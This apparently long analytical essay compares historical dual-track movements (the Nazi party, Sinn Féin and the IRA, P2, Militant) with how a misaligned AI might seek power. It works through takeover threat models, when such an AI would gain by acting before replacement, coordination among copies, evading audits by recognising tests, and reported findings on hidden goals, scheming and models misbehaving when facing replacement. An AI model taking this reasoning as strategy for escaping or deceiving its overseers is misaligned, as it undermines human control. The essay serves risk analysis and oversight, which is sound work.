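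Quicker thinking could have helped the Nazi party write its leaflets, choose its candidates and plan its rallies sooner. It would not have brought the Depression forward, and most voters had ignored the party before the Depression. Hindenburg's refusal to appoint Hitler in August 1932 then delayed him by almost six more months, during which the party lost 34 seats at another election. Quick thinking would have helped most in the final weeks of bargaining, when working out within minutes what each rival would accept would have been a real advantage. Papen and Hitler met at a banker's house in Cologne on 4 January 1933, and Hitler was chancellor 26 days later.

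Sinn Féin took more than twice as long. In October 1981 its conference backed contesting elections, and its first ministers, Martin McGuinness and Bairbre de Brún, took office in Northern Ireland in December 1999. Adams began talks with John Hume, the leader of the moderate nationalist party, in January 1988, but the IRA did not call its ceasefire until August 1994. It resumed bombing in February 1996 and stopped again in July 1997. The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 settled how the parties would share power, but they did not begin doing so for nearly twenty months, mainly because unionists would not sit in government with Sinn Féin while the IRA kept its weapons.

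Faster drafting might have saved the negotiators some weeks, but it would have done little to reduce the unionists' distrust, because they wanted to see whether the IRA would disarm and keep the peace, and they could only learn that by waiting.

### What faster thinking would save

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" partly by its ability to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He adds that the response time of the physical world, or of the software the AI uses, may limit this speed. Later in the essay, he writes of AI systems operating hundreds of times faster than people, but also of taking ten mental actions for each of ours. These figures are estimates for a system he expects to exist.

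Existing systems already reach this range on some tasks. According to Digital Today, which relays another outlet's account of British government tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a problem in analysing compiled software in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. A human expert might need about 12 hours, which makes the model about 70 times faster. The typical advantage is smaller. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

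How much time this saves depends on how much of a campaign consists of thinking. If a campaign takes T years, a share f of it is thinking, and an AI does that part k times faster, the campaign now takes

T × [(1 − f) + f ÷ k]

Suppose that a campaign takes ten years and one fifth of it is thinking. If an AI thinks 100 times faster, the campaign takes

10 × (0.8 + 0.2 ÷ 100) = 8.02 years

or about eight years and one week. Most of the saving comes from the first tenfold increase in speed, which already cuts the campaign to 8.2 years. Even instant thinking could not bring it below eight. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the part of a program that cannot be sped up limits the benefit of speeding up the rest.

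METR's own work gives a small example. To evaluate a model, METR runs about 1,000 attempts at its tasks. This should in theory take about a day, but it takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks and people have to check suspicious results.

The one-fifth share is invented, and the true share would depend on the route to power. An AI that mostly sold software and advice might spend four fifths of its time on work it could speed up. The ten-year campaign would then take just over two years. Better thinking might also shorten the waiting by avoiding mistakes. The Nazis lost more than a year to the failed putsch and its aftermath, and a better strategist might not have attempted it.

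An AI could also earn some kinds of trust faster than Sinn Féin did. Its copies might complete millions of tasks in a month, giving customers a long record to judge it by. But routine work is weak evidence of how the AI would behave when it had a real chance to take power, which is the equivalent of what unionists wanted to know about the IRA.

### How fast an AI can break into a network

The best public evidence on the speed of the unlawful track comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models by having them attack simulated computer networks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in this spring's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in six out of ten attempts and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in three out of ten.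 AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate systems for ordinary business, administration and research. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no route deliberately built in for the attacker to find. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI announced that two such models had solved it.

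Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the typical times and costs, and Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) gives the number of successes.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
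| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The five hours in the headlines was the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs. Its typical run took about three times as long.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had automatic protection but no human or AI to respond to an intrusion. One Windows protective feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

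However, Haigh also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI told readers to treat the results as a minimum, because the models' behaviour suggested they could do more than AISI had measured. The models were doing what the testers had asked, so the results are evidence of their abilities but not of any aims of their own.

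### Tracks that move at different speeds

An AI may therefore be able to complete an intrusion overnight, but it cannot speed up an election, a ministerial appointment or a full lawsuit in the same way. For example, lawmakers are not expected to consider Delaware's draft law on AI companies for about seven months. In that time, GPT-6.2 Astra could solve Zero Energy more than 300 times in a row at its median speed.

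In the human movements, the lawful and unlawful tracks moved at similar enough speeds for one to help the other. In April 1932, the German government banned the SA. Papen became chancellor at the start of June and lifted the ban two weeks later, in return for the Nazis' promise to tolerate his government. The SA had held together during the ban and went straight back to fighting in the streets. The Irish republicans' lawful track helped their unlawful one more. Sinn Féin's negotiators helped secure the early release of paramilitary prisoners, and more than 400 from republican and loyalist groups were free by the summer of 2000.

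This pattern depends on whether people on the unlawful track can wait for political help. SA men could wait two months for a friendlier chancellor, and prisoners had no choice but to wait years for an agreement. An AI that broke into a network overnight might need protection by the end of the week, when the owner noticed, and political allies it expected to gain in three years would come too late to help.

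The AI could instead delay the intrusion until it had political protection, but then its speed would help it very little. Breaking in early and saving the access for later would also be difficult, because access to a network does not last long. Haigh advises organisations to deal with weaknesses within hours, not days, whereas a deputy in the Reichstag could hold a seat for up to four years.

The mismatch in speed is smaller for an AI whose lawful track is commercial, because a popular system can reach many companies within weeks. Firms that profit from it could then protect it long before an election was due, at least until a serious incident turned them against it.

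Institutions can also move quickly once someone has taken office. Hitler waited almost eight years to become chancellor, but only 52 days after his appointment the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let his government make laws without parliament. Political calendars delay outsiders much more than officeholders. An AI that had won over a head of government would face fewer delays than one trying to build support from below.

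Speed also creates problems for people trying to keep up with AI. AISI spent five months working on a range called Zero Energy, but the strongest models solved it on their first attempt, so it could not show where they fail. Once a company notices that its model is misbehaving, it can usually switch the model off without waiting for a new law.

### How long a task an AI can finish

Finishing an intrusion in fifteen hours is very different from following a plan for eight years. METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of how well AIs handle long tasks. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve to show how an AI's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the AI is predicted to succeed half the time.

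A horizon of eight hours means that an AI has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person eight hours. The AI may finish in much less time, so the horizon is not a measure of how long it can work alone. METR also does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because separate workers could solve them at the same time.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes, and found that horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. The next version, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR had too few tasks that the best models failed, so it could not determine the upper limit of their abilities. It had also measured how long humans took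 on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. By May it was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). According to press reports that Faisal summarises in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of these tasks is doubling every 3.6 months.

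The models did much worse when the work called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Political strategy is more like these tasks than like repairing software, because it is often unclear for years whether a decision was right.

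Results from everyday work are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. Both rates had at least doubled since March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the length of task agents complete 80 per cent of the time is about nine minutes inside Google and 16 inside OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests. METR's charts are usually read at a 50 per cent success rate, which explains some of the gap, but Naam finds that estimates based on METR's tasks are more than thirty times too high even at 80 per cent.

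If the doubling continued at the November rate, METR's measure would grow from a working week to an eight-year political career in a little over two and a half years. Eight years of full-time work is about 16,000 hours, or 400 working weeks, so reaching it would take between eight and nine doublings. But this would only show that an AI could do 16,000 hours of work on a well-defined task, not how quickly voters or ministers would respond.

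A secret campaign also needs much greater reliability than 50 or even 80 per cent. Suppose an AI has a 1 per cent chance each week of making a mistake that ends its campaign. Its chance of lasting eight years is then 0.99⁴¹⁶, or about 1.5 per cent. METR does not report horizons at 99 per cent reliability because measuring them would require many more tasks, and very short ones. The movements survived many mistakes, including some that put their leaders in prison, so the calculation matters only if an AI is less able to recover than they were.

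### Models that last months

An AI pursuing a long plan also might not be running when the plan pays off. Hitler led the Nazi party throughout its eight years in opposition. Adams was already vice-president of Sinn Féin in 1981 and was its president when the party entered government. AI models do not stay in public use nearly as long.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 to software developers on 27 February 2025 and ended their access on 14 July, less than five months later. Its o1-preview was available from September 2024 to July 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it 22 months later, in January 2026. METR could not retest some models for its January update because their developers had withdrawn them.

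New models now arrive even faster. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra was available by late November, when thezvi reviewed it in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Companies usually move their most important work to the new model after a release, though the previous one stays in use for a while.

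A campaign as long as the Nazis' would therefore outlast four successive models with the lifespan of Claude 3 Opus, or about twenty with GPT-4.5's. Each successor would have to share the first model's goals. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of doing so, the goals would have about a 66 per cent chance of surviving four replacements and about a 12 per cent chance of surviving twenty.

Real successors would not be independent. Developers often train successive models on similar data with similar methods, so a flaw they miss could reappear in each model without any plan to preserve it. A model that helped build its successor might also try to influence it. But developers train new models partly to correct flaws in the old ones. Even two misaligned models might have different goals, in which case the second would have no reason to complete the first one's plan.

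A misaligned AI may have a reason to act early if it will soon be replaced. Suppose that its chance of success is 10 per cent now and would be 60 per cent in two years, and that failure is equally bad for it at either time. Waiting makes sense only if there is more than a one in six chance that an AI with the same goals will still be in a position to act. If AIs are replaced frequently, the chance could easily be lower than that. This fits the Hugging Face incident, where recruiters preferred agents that had little left to lose.

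However, an AI that would do better to act now than to wait may still do best by not acting at all. In Carlsmith's terms, if an AI values success at 10 and failure at 0, an attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success has an expected value of 1. If the AI values continuing its lawful work until retirement at 2, it should not make the attempt. The threat of replacement is therefore most dangerous when the AI places little value on continuing that work. An early attempt would also come from a weaker AI, which makes failure more likely and gives developers a warning before stronger models arrive.

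Developers can make waiting more attractive. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, partly because some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. But keeping the weights only makes it possible to run a model again. It would do little to reassure an AI that cared about an outcome in the world and expected its successor to work against that outcome.

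## Mass support and public ideology: what an AI could do without

A developer can retire a model when it chooses, and usually few people outside the company object. Governments found the dual-track movements much harder to get rid of because each had a mass base, a large body of supporters who gave it votes, recruits, money, information and shelter. Each also had a public ideology, which it used to explain its purpose to those supporters. A misaligned AI would probably start with neither, and its prospects would depend partly on how much of this help it could replace or do without.

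### What a mass base supplied

*The Social Composition of the Nazi Party in Eutin, 1925–32* (2008) distinguishes the millions who voted for the Nazi party from the far smaller number who joined it. The SA was smaller still. The table combines the paper's membership figures with those in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Adolf Hitler and the Nazi Rise to Power, 1918–1933* and *The SA*.

| Year | Share of the national vote | Party members | SA members |
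|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 2.6% (May) | about 100,000 | – |
| 1930 | 18.3% (September) | 170,000–180,000 (February) | 60,000 |
| 1931 | no national election | 806,294 (end of year) | 77,000 (January), 221,000 (November) |
| 1932 | 37.3% (July), 33.1% (November) | 850,000–900,000 (May) | 445,000 (August) |

The Nazi Party won 13.7 million votes in July 1932, about 31 for every man in the SA. Those votes gave Hitler bargaining power with Papen and Hindenburg. Members paid dues and campaigned. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the Nazis held tens of thousands of events across Germany in the month before the September 1930 election. SA men guarded the party's meetings and disrupted those of other parties.

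Sinn Féin's base was much smaller. In the British general election of June 1983 the party won 102,701 votes, between 13 and 14 per cent of the Northern Ireland vote. Its share fell to 11.4 per cent in 1987 and 10.0 per cent in 1992. It recovered to about 16 per cent in May 1997, although the IRA had resumed bombing, and reached 21.7 per cent in 2001, just ahead of the moderate nationalists. The unlawful track could survive on far less support than the lawful one needed. Fewer than 80,000 people voted for Sinn Féin in 1992, yet the IRA kept fighting with several hundred active members.

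Those members relied on neighbours who stored weapons, lent them houses and warned them of patrols. But the same neighbours saw who came and went, and the police could recruit informers among them.

A mass base also makes repression more likely to backfire. In August 1971 the authorities in Northern Ireland began interning suspected republicans without trial. They arrested many of the wrong people, violence rose sharply, and the IRA gained recruits. Ten years later, about 100,000 people attended Bobby Sands's funeral.

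The SA had a similar effect on the German government in December 1932, when the defence ministry claimed that the army could not cope with risings by the workers and the SA during a Polish invasion. Weimarer Republik's *December 1932* calls this scenario unrealistic and explains that the army's leaders used it to show that they had lost confidence in Papen. The claim is therefore poor evidence of what the SA could have done. But the ministry could hardly have cited the SA as such a threat in 1923, when it had about 3,000 men.

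Large followings can also turn on their leaders. By April 1934 the SA had four million members, and its chief of staff, Ernst Röhm, wanted it to absorb the army. Hitler had him and other SA leaders murdered that summer. An AI with no mass base would at least avoid this kind of conflict.

### Substitutes for supporters

Recruits would be the easiest for an AI to replace, because a copy does not need persuading to join. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) estimates that by 2030 a leading AI company could run between one and ten billion copies of a system as capable as a person. Each would work about five times a person's hours, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The estimate assumes that by then AI will need no more computing power than the human brain for the same work, which may prove wrong. Unlike a movement's volunteers, the copies would also depend on computing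 power that someone else owns and can withdraw.

An AI in wide use might also have better information than any network of sympathisers, since people give it their contracts, emails and plans. But a single copy sees only a small part of this, and developers can restrict what it remembers or passes on.

Shelter is harder. A fugitive can sleep on a stranger's sofa, but a large model needs specialised computers, which have owners, electricity bills and network traffic. Money raises the legal problem discussed earlier, since whatever an AI earns belongs to someone else.

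An AI has no real substitute for votes. It can shift opinions in conversation, at least for a while, but the votes it wins go to a human candidate, who may then ignore it. It could not claim to speak for a third of the electorate, as Hitler did when he demanded the chancellorship.

Users might make it politically harder to crack down on an AI. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to the old model and complained so loudly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o tried to bring this about, and the protesters wanted to keep a familiar companion, not to put an AI in power. Their complaints still delayed a shutdown, but only by about six months. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite further protests, after announcing that only 0.1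 per cent of users still chose it each day.

Organisations that build their work around an AI give its developer a stronger reason to hesitate before switching it off. If a hospital or a bank would stop functioning without the system, a shutdown would harm people who have done nothing wrong. But such an organisation can usually work with any sufficiently capable model, so it can move to an older version or a competitor's. Republican voters in West Belfast, by contrast, were attached to Sinn Féin in particular. Dependence would protect a misaligned AI best if the available substitutes had the same fault or if switching took months.

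### What a public ideology did

Ideology brought the Nazi party recruits it could not have paid. The party promised a strong, united nation, and after its poor result in the 1928 election it adapted this promise to farmers, shopkeepers and clerks. It also toned down its most extreme antisemitic proposals, but a movement cannot easily hide beliefs it has taught its followers. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the Nazis stopped mentioning their plan to strip Jews of citizenship, while their newspapers went on attacking Jews and their supporters went on chanting in the streets.

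Public ideology also let people far from the leadership act alike without orders. In February 1934 Werner Willikens, a Nazi official in the Prussian agriculture ministry, told colleagues that Hitler could hardly order everything he intended, and that everyone had a duty to work towards what he would want. An official who followed this advice needed no secret message, so later investigators would find none.

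But opponents could read the same programme. In April 1928, three weeks before he won his seat, Joseph Goebbels wrote in his newspaper that the Nazis were entering parliament to arm themselves "with weapons from democracy's arsenal". The conservatives who brought Hitler to power had every chance to know this plan, and they were willing to overlook whatever they found distasteful because they hoped to use Hitler's popularity.

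Shared training could give an AI's copies much of the coordination that ideology gave Willikens's colleagues. Two copies that respond in the same way to the same opportunity may not need to communicate, although different instructions or information can still lead them to act differently. The AI would also not need speeches to win over its copies, as it would with people. Secret aims make it harder to win human support, because the AI cannot ask anyone to risk prison for a cause it will not name. It might instead encourage an existing campaign, such as one against regulating AI. The campaigners would be sincere, but they would follow the AI only as far as their own cause required.

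An AI that kept silent about its aims would leave its opponents with no programme to read. Whether they could discover those aims by other means is a technical question, and it matters more if the AI could really manage without human followers.

### Rulers who no longer need people

Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask how a small group, or even one person, might seize a state with the help of AI systems. They assume systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers and manual workers. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

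1. Even dictators rely on other people. Armies need soldiers, governments need officials and economies need workers, and this dependence spreads power through society because people can refuse.
2. Refusal has been an important check on coups. Mature democracies rarely experience military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.
3. Advanced AI could do these people's work. A leader has to earn and keep human loyalty, but a developer could build AI systems that obey one person.
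4. A plotter would not have to automate a whole army. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because they managed to keep other forces from intervening.
5. After the coup, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve little, because AI could do the strikers' jobs. The ruler could eventually replace even his own allies.

Forethought describes three things that would make such a coup easier. Leaders might openly obtain systems that put their orders first, as when a head of state insists during a crisis that military robots obey him. Someone might secretly build systems that are loyal to him. Or a few people might keep the most powerful AI for themselves, so that nobody else has the means to stop them.

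Much of the argument about human plotters also applies to a misaligned AI. Any would-be ruler who depends on people has to worry that they will refuse, and strikers lose their leverage once machines can do their jobs, whoever controls the machines. But a misaligned AI would have more difficulty getting the machines to obey. A president can demand obedience as commander-in-chief, and a chief executive can instruct her engineers. A misaligned AI holds no office and cannot openly ask for systems that are loyal to it. The systems would have to share its goals already, or it would have to gain control of them by hacking them or influencing how people train them.

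The human case is most likely to turn into the AI case through influence over training. Forethought expects that once AI systems do most of a company's research, an executive could tell one generation to make the next secretly loyal to him, with few human staff left to notice. A misaligned AI doing the same research might give its successors its own goals without any executive's involvement. It would have to know how to transfer those goals reliably, a problem human developers have not solved for their own goals.

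Exclusive access carries over less well to an AI. An executive can reserve the best model for himself. An AI always has its own abilities, but it does not decide who else may use the same model or whether a competitor has a better one.

Forethought's report contains little on misaligned AI, but it notes that a plotter might stage a coup without realizing that the AI systems involved were only pretending to be loyal. Forethought thinks such a coup could well succeed for a time, until the systems took power. The plotter would already have replaced the soldiers and officials who might have refused, so the AI would inherit a state that no longer depended on them. Papen made a similar mistake with Hitler, who, unlike the AI, brought millions of supporters.

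The paper stresses that all this requires AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and that open and secret loyalties become dangerous once governments and armies have widely deployed such AI. It recommends, among other measures, that armed forces buy AI from several independent providers and that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup. Using several providers would also hinder a misaligned AI, provided that the other providers' models were not misaligned in the same way.

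### Work that people still do

Workers can stop a seizure of power until machines have replaced them. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing civil servant, as chancellor. The elected government fled, and trade unions called a general strike. Berlin lost its trams, gas, water and electricity, senior officials refused to work for Kapp, and the central bank refused him money. He had soldiers but could not run the country, and the coup collapsed within five days.

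Electricity workers would have even more power over an AI than they had over Kapp, because an AI can't run without electricity, whereas Kapp could still give orders. A large data centre can draw hundreds of megawatts, and its emergency generators usually have fuel for a few days at most. After that, the computers stop unless someone restores the supply or delivers more fuel. A few technicians could disconnect a data centre, while Kapp's opponents needed millions of people to stop work together.

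An AI that seized a data centre could keep using its chips for years, but to replace or add to them it would need one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the leading AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply. Each company depends on thousands of specialised suppliers.

Computers also break. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors in 2024, the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Meta attributed roughly 78 per cent of these interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and staff had to intervene substantially only three times, so a data centre might run for some time with very few people. But software cannot replace a burnt-out part, so every unrepaired fault would leave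 an AI with slightly less computing power.

Robots could eventually do this work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to operate, and that this could fall below $1 once factories mass-produce them. Comparing these costs with wages is useful only for jobs that robots can do, and Forethought agrees that robots still need significant progress before they match people at all tasks.

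Governing requires a public that mostly obeys, which machine labour does not supply by itself. People pay taxes, report crimes and stop at red lights even when no police officer is present. AI surveillance could find more of those who refused, and robots could punish them, but both would have to operate on a very large scale if millions refused at once. An AI that wanted only energy and materials, not to run a society, would need much less compliance. It might only have to control a few industrial regions and keep everyone else from interfering.

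While people still do these jobs, a misaligned AI has a reason to wait and to promote automation in the meantime. It could often do so lawfully, as a good engineer or a persuasive adviser. But it has less reason to wait if newer models frequently replace older ones.

### Hidden networks inside larger bodies

An AI could seek power without a mass base, as some human groups have. Propaganda Due, known as P2, was a secret Masonic lodge in Italy led by Licio Gelli, a businessman and former fascist. According to Time's *Italy*, he recruited members mainly for their wealth and position, and initiates swore an oath of secrecy. In March 1981, magistrates investigating a fraudulent financier, Michele Sindona, had police search Gelli's premises at Castiglion Fibocchi in Tuscany. The police found a list of 962 names, including those of ministers, generals and heads of the secret services. The government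 published the list in May and fell within days.

Many of those listed said they had never belonged. *Relazione di maggioranza*, the 1984 majority report of the parliamentary inquiry that Anselmi chaired, therefore compared the list with other records. For 276 names, investigators found a receipt, an entry in the lodge's accounts and a deposit in Gelli's bank account on the same day or the next. For 262, they had a signature on an application, oath or cheque. A magistrate questioned 671 of the people listed. Of these, 235 denied membership, but the inquiry had documents that contradicted 116 of the denials.

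Anselmi judged the list genuine but probably incomplete. Gelli had told a magazine in 1976 that the lodge had 2,400 members, which may have been a boast. A letter he wrote in 1979 is better evidence, because it named eight senior Freemasons who belonged to the lodge but would not appear on its list.

The posts that members held mattered more than their number. P2's list included the director-general who ran the Treasury and the secretary general of the foreign ministry, who saw almost everything of importance in their ministries. The lodge also gained control of Italy's largest publishing group through its financial connections. Anselmi called its aim "control" rather than government. The lodge's written plan proposed to select politicians and work through them, so that others would take public responsibility. P2 did not need voters of its own because the parties it worked through already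 had them.

P2 had little need of a shared creed either. Anselmi described its idea of power as "pre-ideological" and thought that the organisation owed its effectiveness more to a system of mutual advantage than to any common final aim. An AI might also use mutual advantage to hold a network of human proxies together. Gelli was open about his own views, though. As Time reported, he told a court in Bologna in 1976 that Italy should become a presidential republic, and some former members said that others had joined to keep the Communists out of government.

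How far P2 followed a single plan remains disputed. Anselmi wrote that the inquiry had learned as much from silences and omissions as from documents, often more, and she inferred that unknown forces stood above Gelli. Reasoning from silences can lead an investigator to see a conspiracy where there were only favours and frauds. In 1994 a Rome court acquitted leading P2 members of the charge of political conspiracy. The membership records are strong evidence that the network existed, but there is much weaker evidence that it followed a single plan.

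The Militant tendency was a Trotskyist organisation whose members joined the British Labour Party, a mass party, and claimed to be only supporters of a newspaper called *Militant*. They published their aims in the newspaper every week but concealed their organisation, which had its own leaders, discipline and paid staff, in breach of Labour's rules. They did not use violence, and joining Labour was legal, so Militant was not a dual-track movement in the full sense.

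Militant had a few hundred members when it took over Labour's youth wing in the early 1970s, and it grew to several thousand in the 1980s. In 1983 Labour won control of Liverpool city council with Militant's supporters in a leading role, and two Militant supporters entered parliament as Labour MPs. Most people who voted for these candidates were voting for Labour rather than for Militant, so Militant could use Labour's mass base without building its own.

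Labour's leaders knew about Militant by 1975, when Reg Underhill, the party's national agent, reported on it, but the national executive did nothing. It expelled the five editors of Militant's newspaper in 1983 and began a wider purge only after the party leader, Neil Kinnock, denounced the Liverpool council in October 1985. Many members who disagreed with Militant had opposed expulsions as a witch-hunt.

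The Treasury official and Militant are closer than the Nazis or Sinn Féin to an AI that works quietly through organisations it does not own. The official's case suggests that an AI's position may matter more than the number of its copies. One copy that approves payments or manages security could be more dangerous than a million that answer customers' questions, so developers who want to limit the risk should look first at what each copy can access. Militant's case suggests that people inside an organisation may protect an infiltrator for their own reasons, even after someone has reported the infiltrator.

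A general who joined P2 already held his rank lawfully, whereas an AI has only the access someone has granted it, which the owner can revoke without a disciplinary hearing. P2's members could also interfere with an investigation in person. During the search at Castiglion Fibocchi, a superior put improper pressure on the colonel in charge, Vincenzo Bianchi, and Bianchi reported him. A misaligned AI could attempt something similar only if it had access to the investigators or their computers.

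Hidden networks also leave much less evidence than open movements. Historians can follow the Nazi party through elections, newspapers and open quarrels, while P2's history comes largely from seized papers and the testimony of people with reasons to lie. Hidden networks match an AI's situation better, but open movements provide better evidence about particular mechanisms, such as how voters protect a party from a ban.

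### Looking for hidden goals in a model

Gelli kept a list, accounts and a written plan, and his secretary typed the updates. A misaligned AI need not write down its aims, but its developers can examine it in ways that no Italian magistrate could have examined Gelli. They can search its training data, read the reasoning it writes before acting, and study the numbers inside it as it works. They can also run the same model from the same starting point through thousands of invented situations to see how its behavior changes, which a state could not do with a party leader even if it had spies in his party.

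Experiments show that this can work. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported training a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that goal. Four other teams, who had not been told the goal, then tried to find it. The three that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only converse with the model as a customer would, failed.

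A larger set of tests called AuditBench, released in early 2026, contains 56 models with planted behaviours that they do not admit to when asked. One of these behaviours is secret loyalty to a particular country. An AI agent investigated the models with very uneven success, which depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. Some tools that produced useful evidence by themselves did not help the agent reach the right answer.

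Access therefore matters, and outsiders may not have enough of it. Forethought warns that auditors could miss a secret loyalty because the leading company has much better AI than they do, or because it will not let them see the model's internals and training data. In April 2025, Forethought thought the deception that developers could train into models was basic and easy to discover, but expected it to become far more sophisticated. It also expected detection to improve, but did not claim to know whether detection would keep up.

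Models can also recognise tests. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this in 2025 by showing models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and others from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for human judges. A model that recognises a test can behave well in it and differently elsewhere.

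Good test results are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on training designed to stop models from secretly breaking rules. The rate at which OpenAI's o3 model did so in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also reasoned more often that it was being tested, and further experiments indicated that this reasoning itself reduced the rule-breaking. So part of the improvement might not carry over to ordinary use.

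Researchers can sometimes study how an AI behaves when it is less able to recognise a test. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic identified patterns inside the model associated with recognising tests and suppressed them. The model then behaved worse in some tests. Police have had no comparable way to suppress a suspect's awareness of being watched. But the method depends on finding the right patterns, and suppressing them may have other effects on the model.

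Written reasoning is easier to read than internal patterns, but it is also easier to make unreliable. OpenAI found in early 2025 that when it penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, the model often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Developers who punish incriminating thoughts may lose their best warning. Reading those thoughts also helps only if somebody acts on what they find, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

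A simple calculation shows how much depends on recognition. Suppose a test exposes a hidden goal with probability d if the model does not recognise the test, and never if it does. If the model recognises a test with probability r, the chance that at least one of n independent tests exposes the goal is

1 − [1 − (1 − r) × d]ⁿ

If d is 50 per cent and r is 80 per cent, a single test has only a 10 per cent chance of success, but twenty tests together have a chance of about 88 per cent. So a model that recognises most tests is still likely to give itself away eventually. But if the model can recognise every test its developers know how to build, r is 100 per cent, and running more of those tests does not improve the chance of success.

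In the experiments with planted goals, somebody always knew which goals the auditors should find. With a new model, nobody knows. Its unwanted goals, if it has any, would have arisen by accident and might look quite different from planted ones. If auditors find nothing, the model may be harmless or they may have missed something. Their verdict deserves more confidence if they recently found planted goals in models of similar ability, using the same tools and access.

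## Discovery: whether exposing one track ends both

If an auditor found a hidden goal in a model, or an investigator caught one of its copies breaking into a network, the AI might still have another route to power. Whether that route survived would depend on how the developer responded. Two tracks have a shared fate if discovering one also ends the other. Governments that knew about both wings of a dual-track movement often acted against only one, sometimes on purpose.

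### Governments that spared one wing

In 1974 the British government legalised Sinn Féin in Northern Ireland, hoping to draw republicans into politics, while the IRA remained illegal. According to Duhart, the Royal Ulster Constabulary, Northern Ireland's police force, asked for a ban on Sinn Féin in the late 1980s. Ministers knew that the membership and command structures of the party and the IRA were "closely related and inter-locked", but decided that a ban would be "inappropriate and ineffective".

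They put up smaller obstacles instead, and Sinn Féin kept operating throughout. From 1988 broadcasters could not transmit the voices of the party's representatives, so they hired actors to speak Gerry Adams's words. In 1990 police arrested Danny Morrison, then the party's director of publicity, during a raid on a house where the IRA was holding an informer. By Duhart's account, Morrison was the only Sinn Féin leader whom prosecutors successfully tied to a violent crime, and an appeal court quashed his conviction in 2008.

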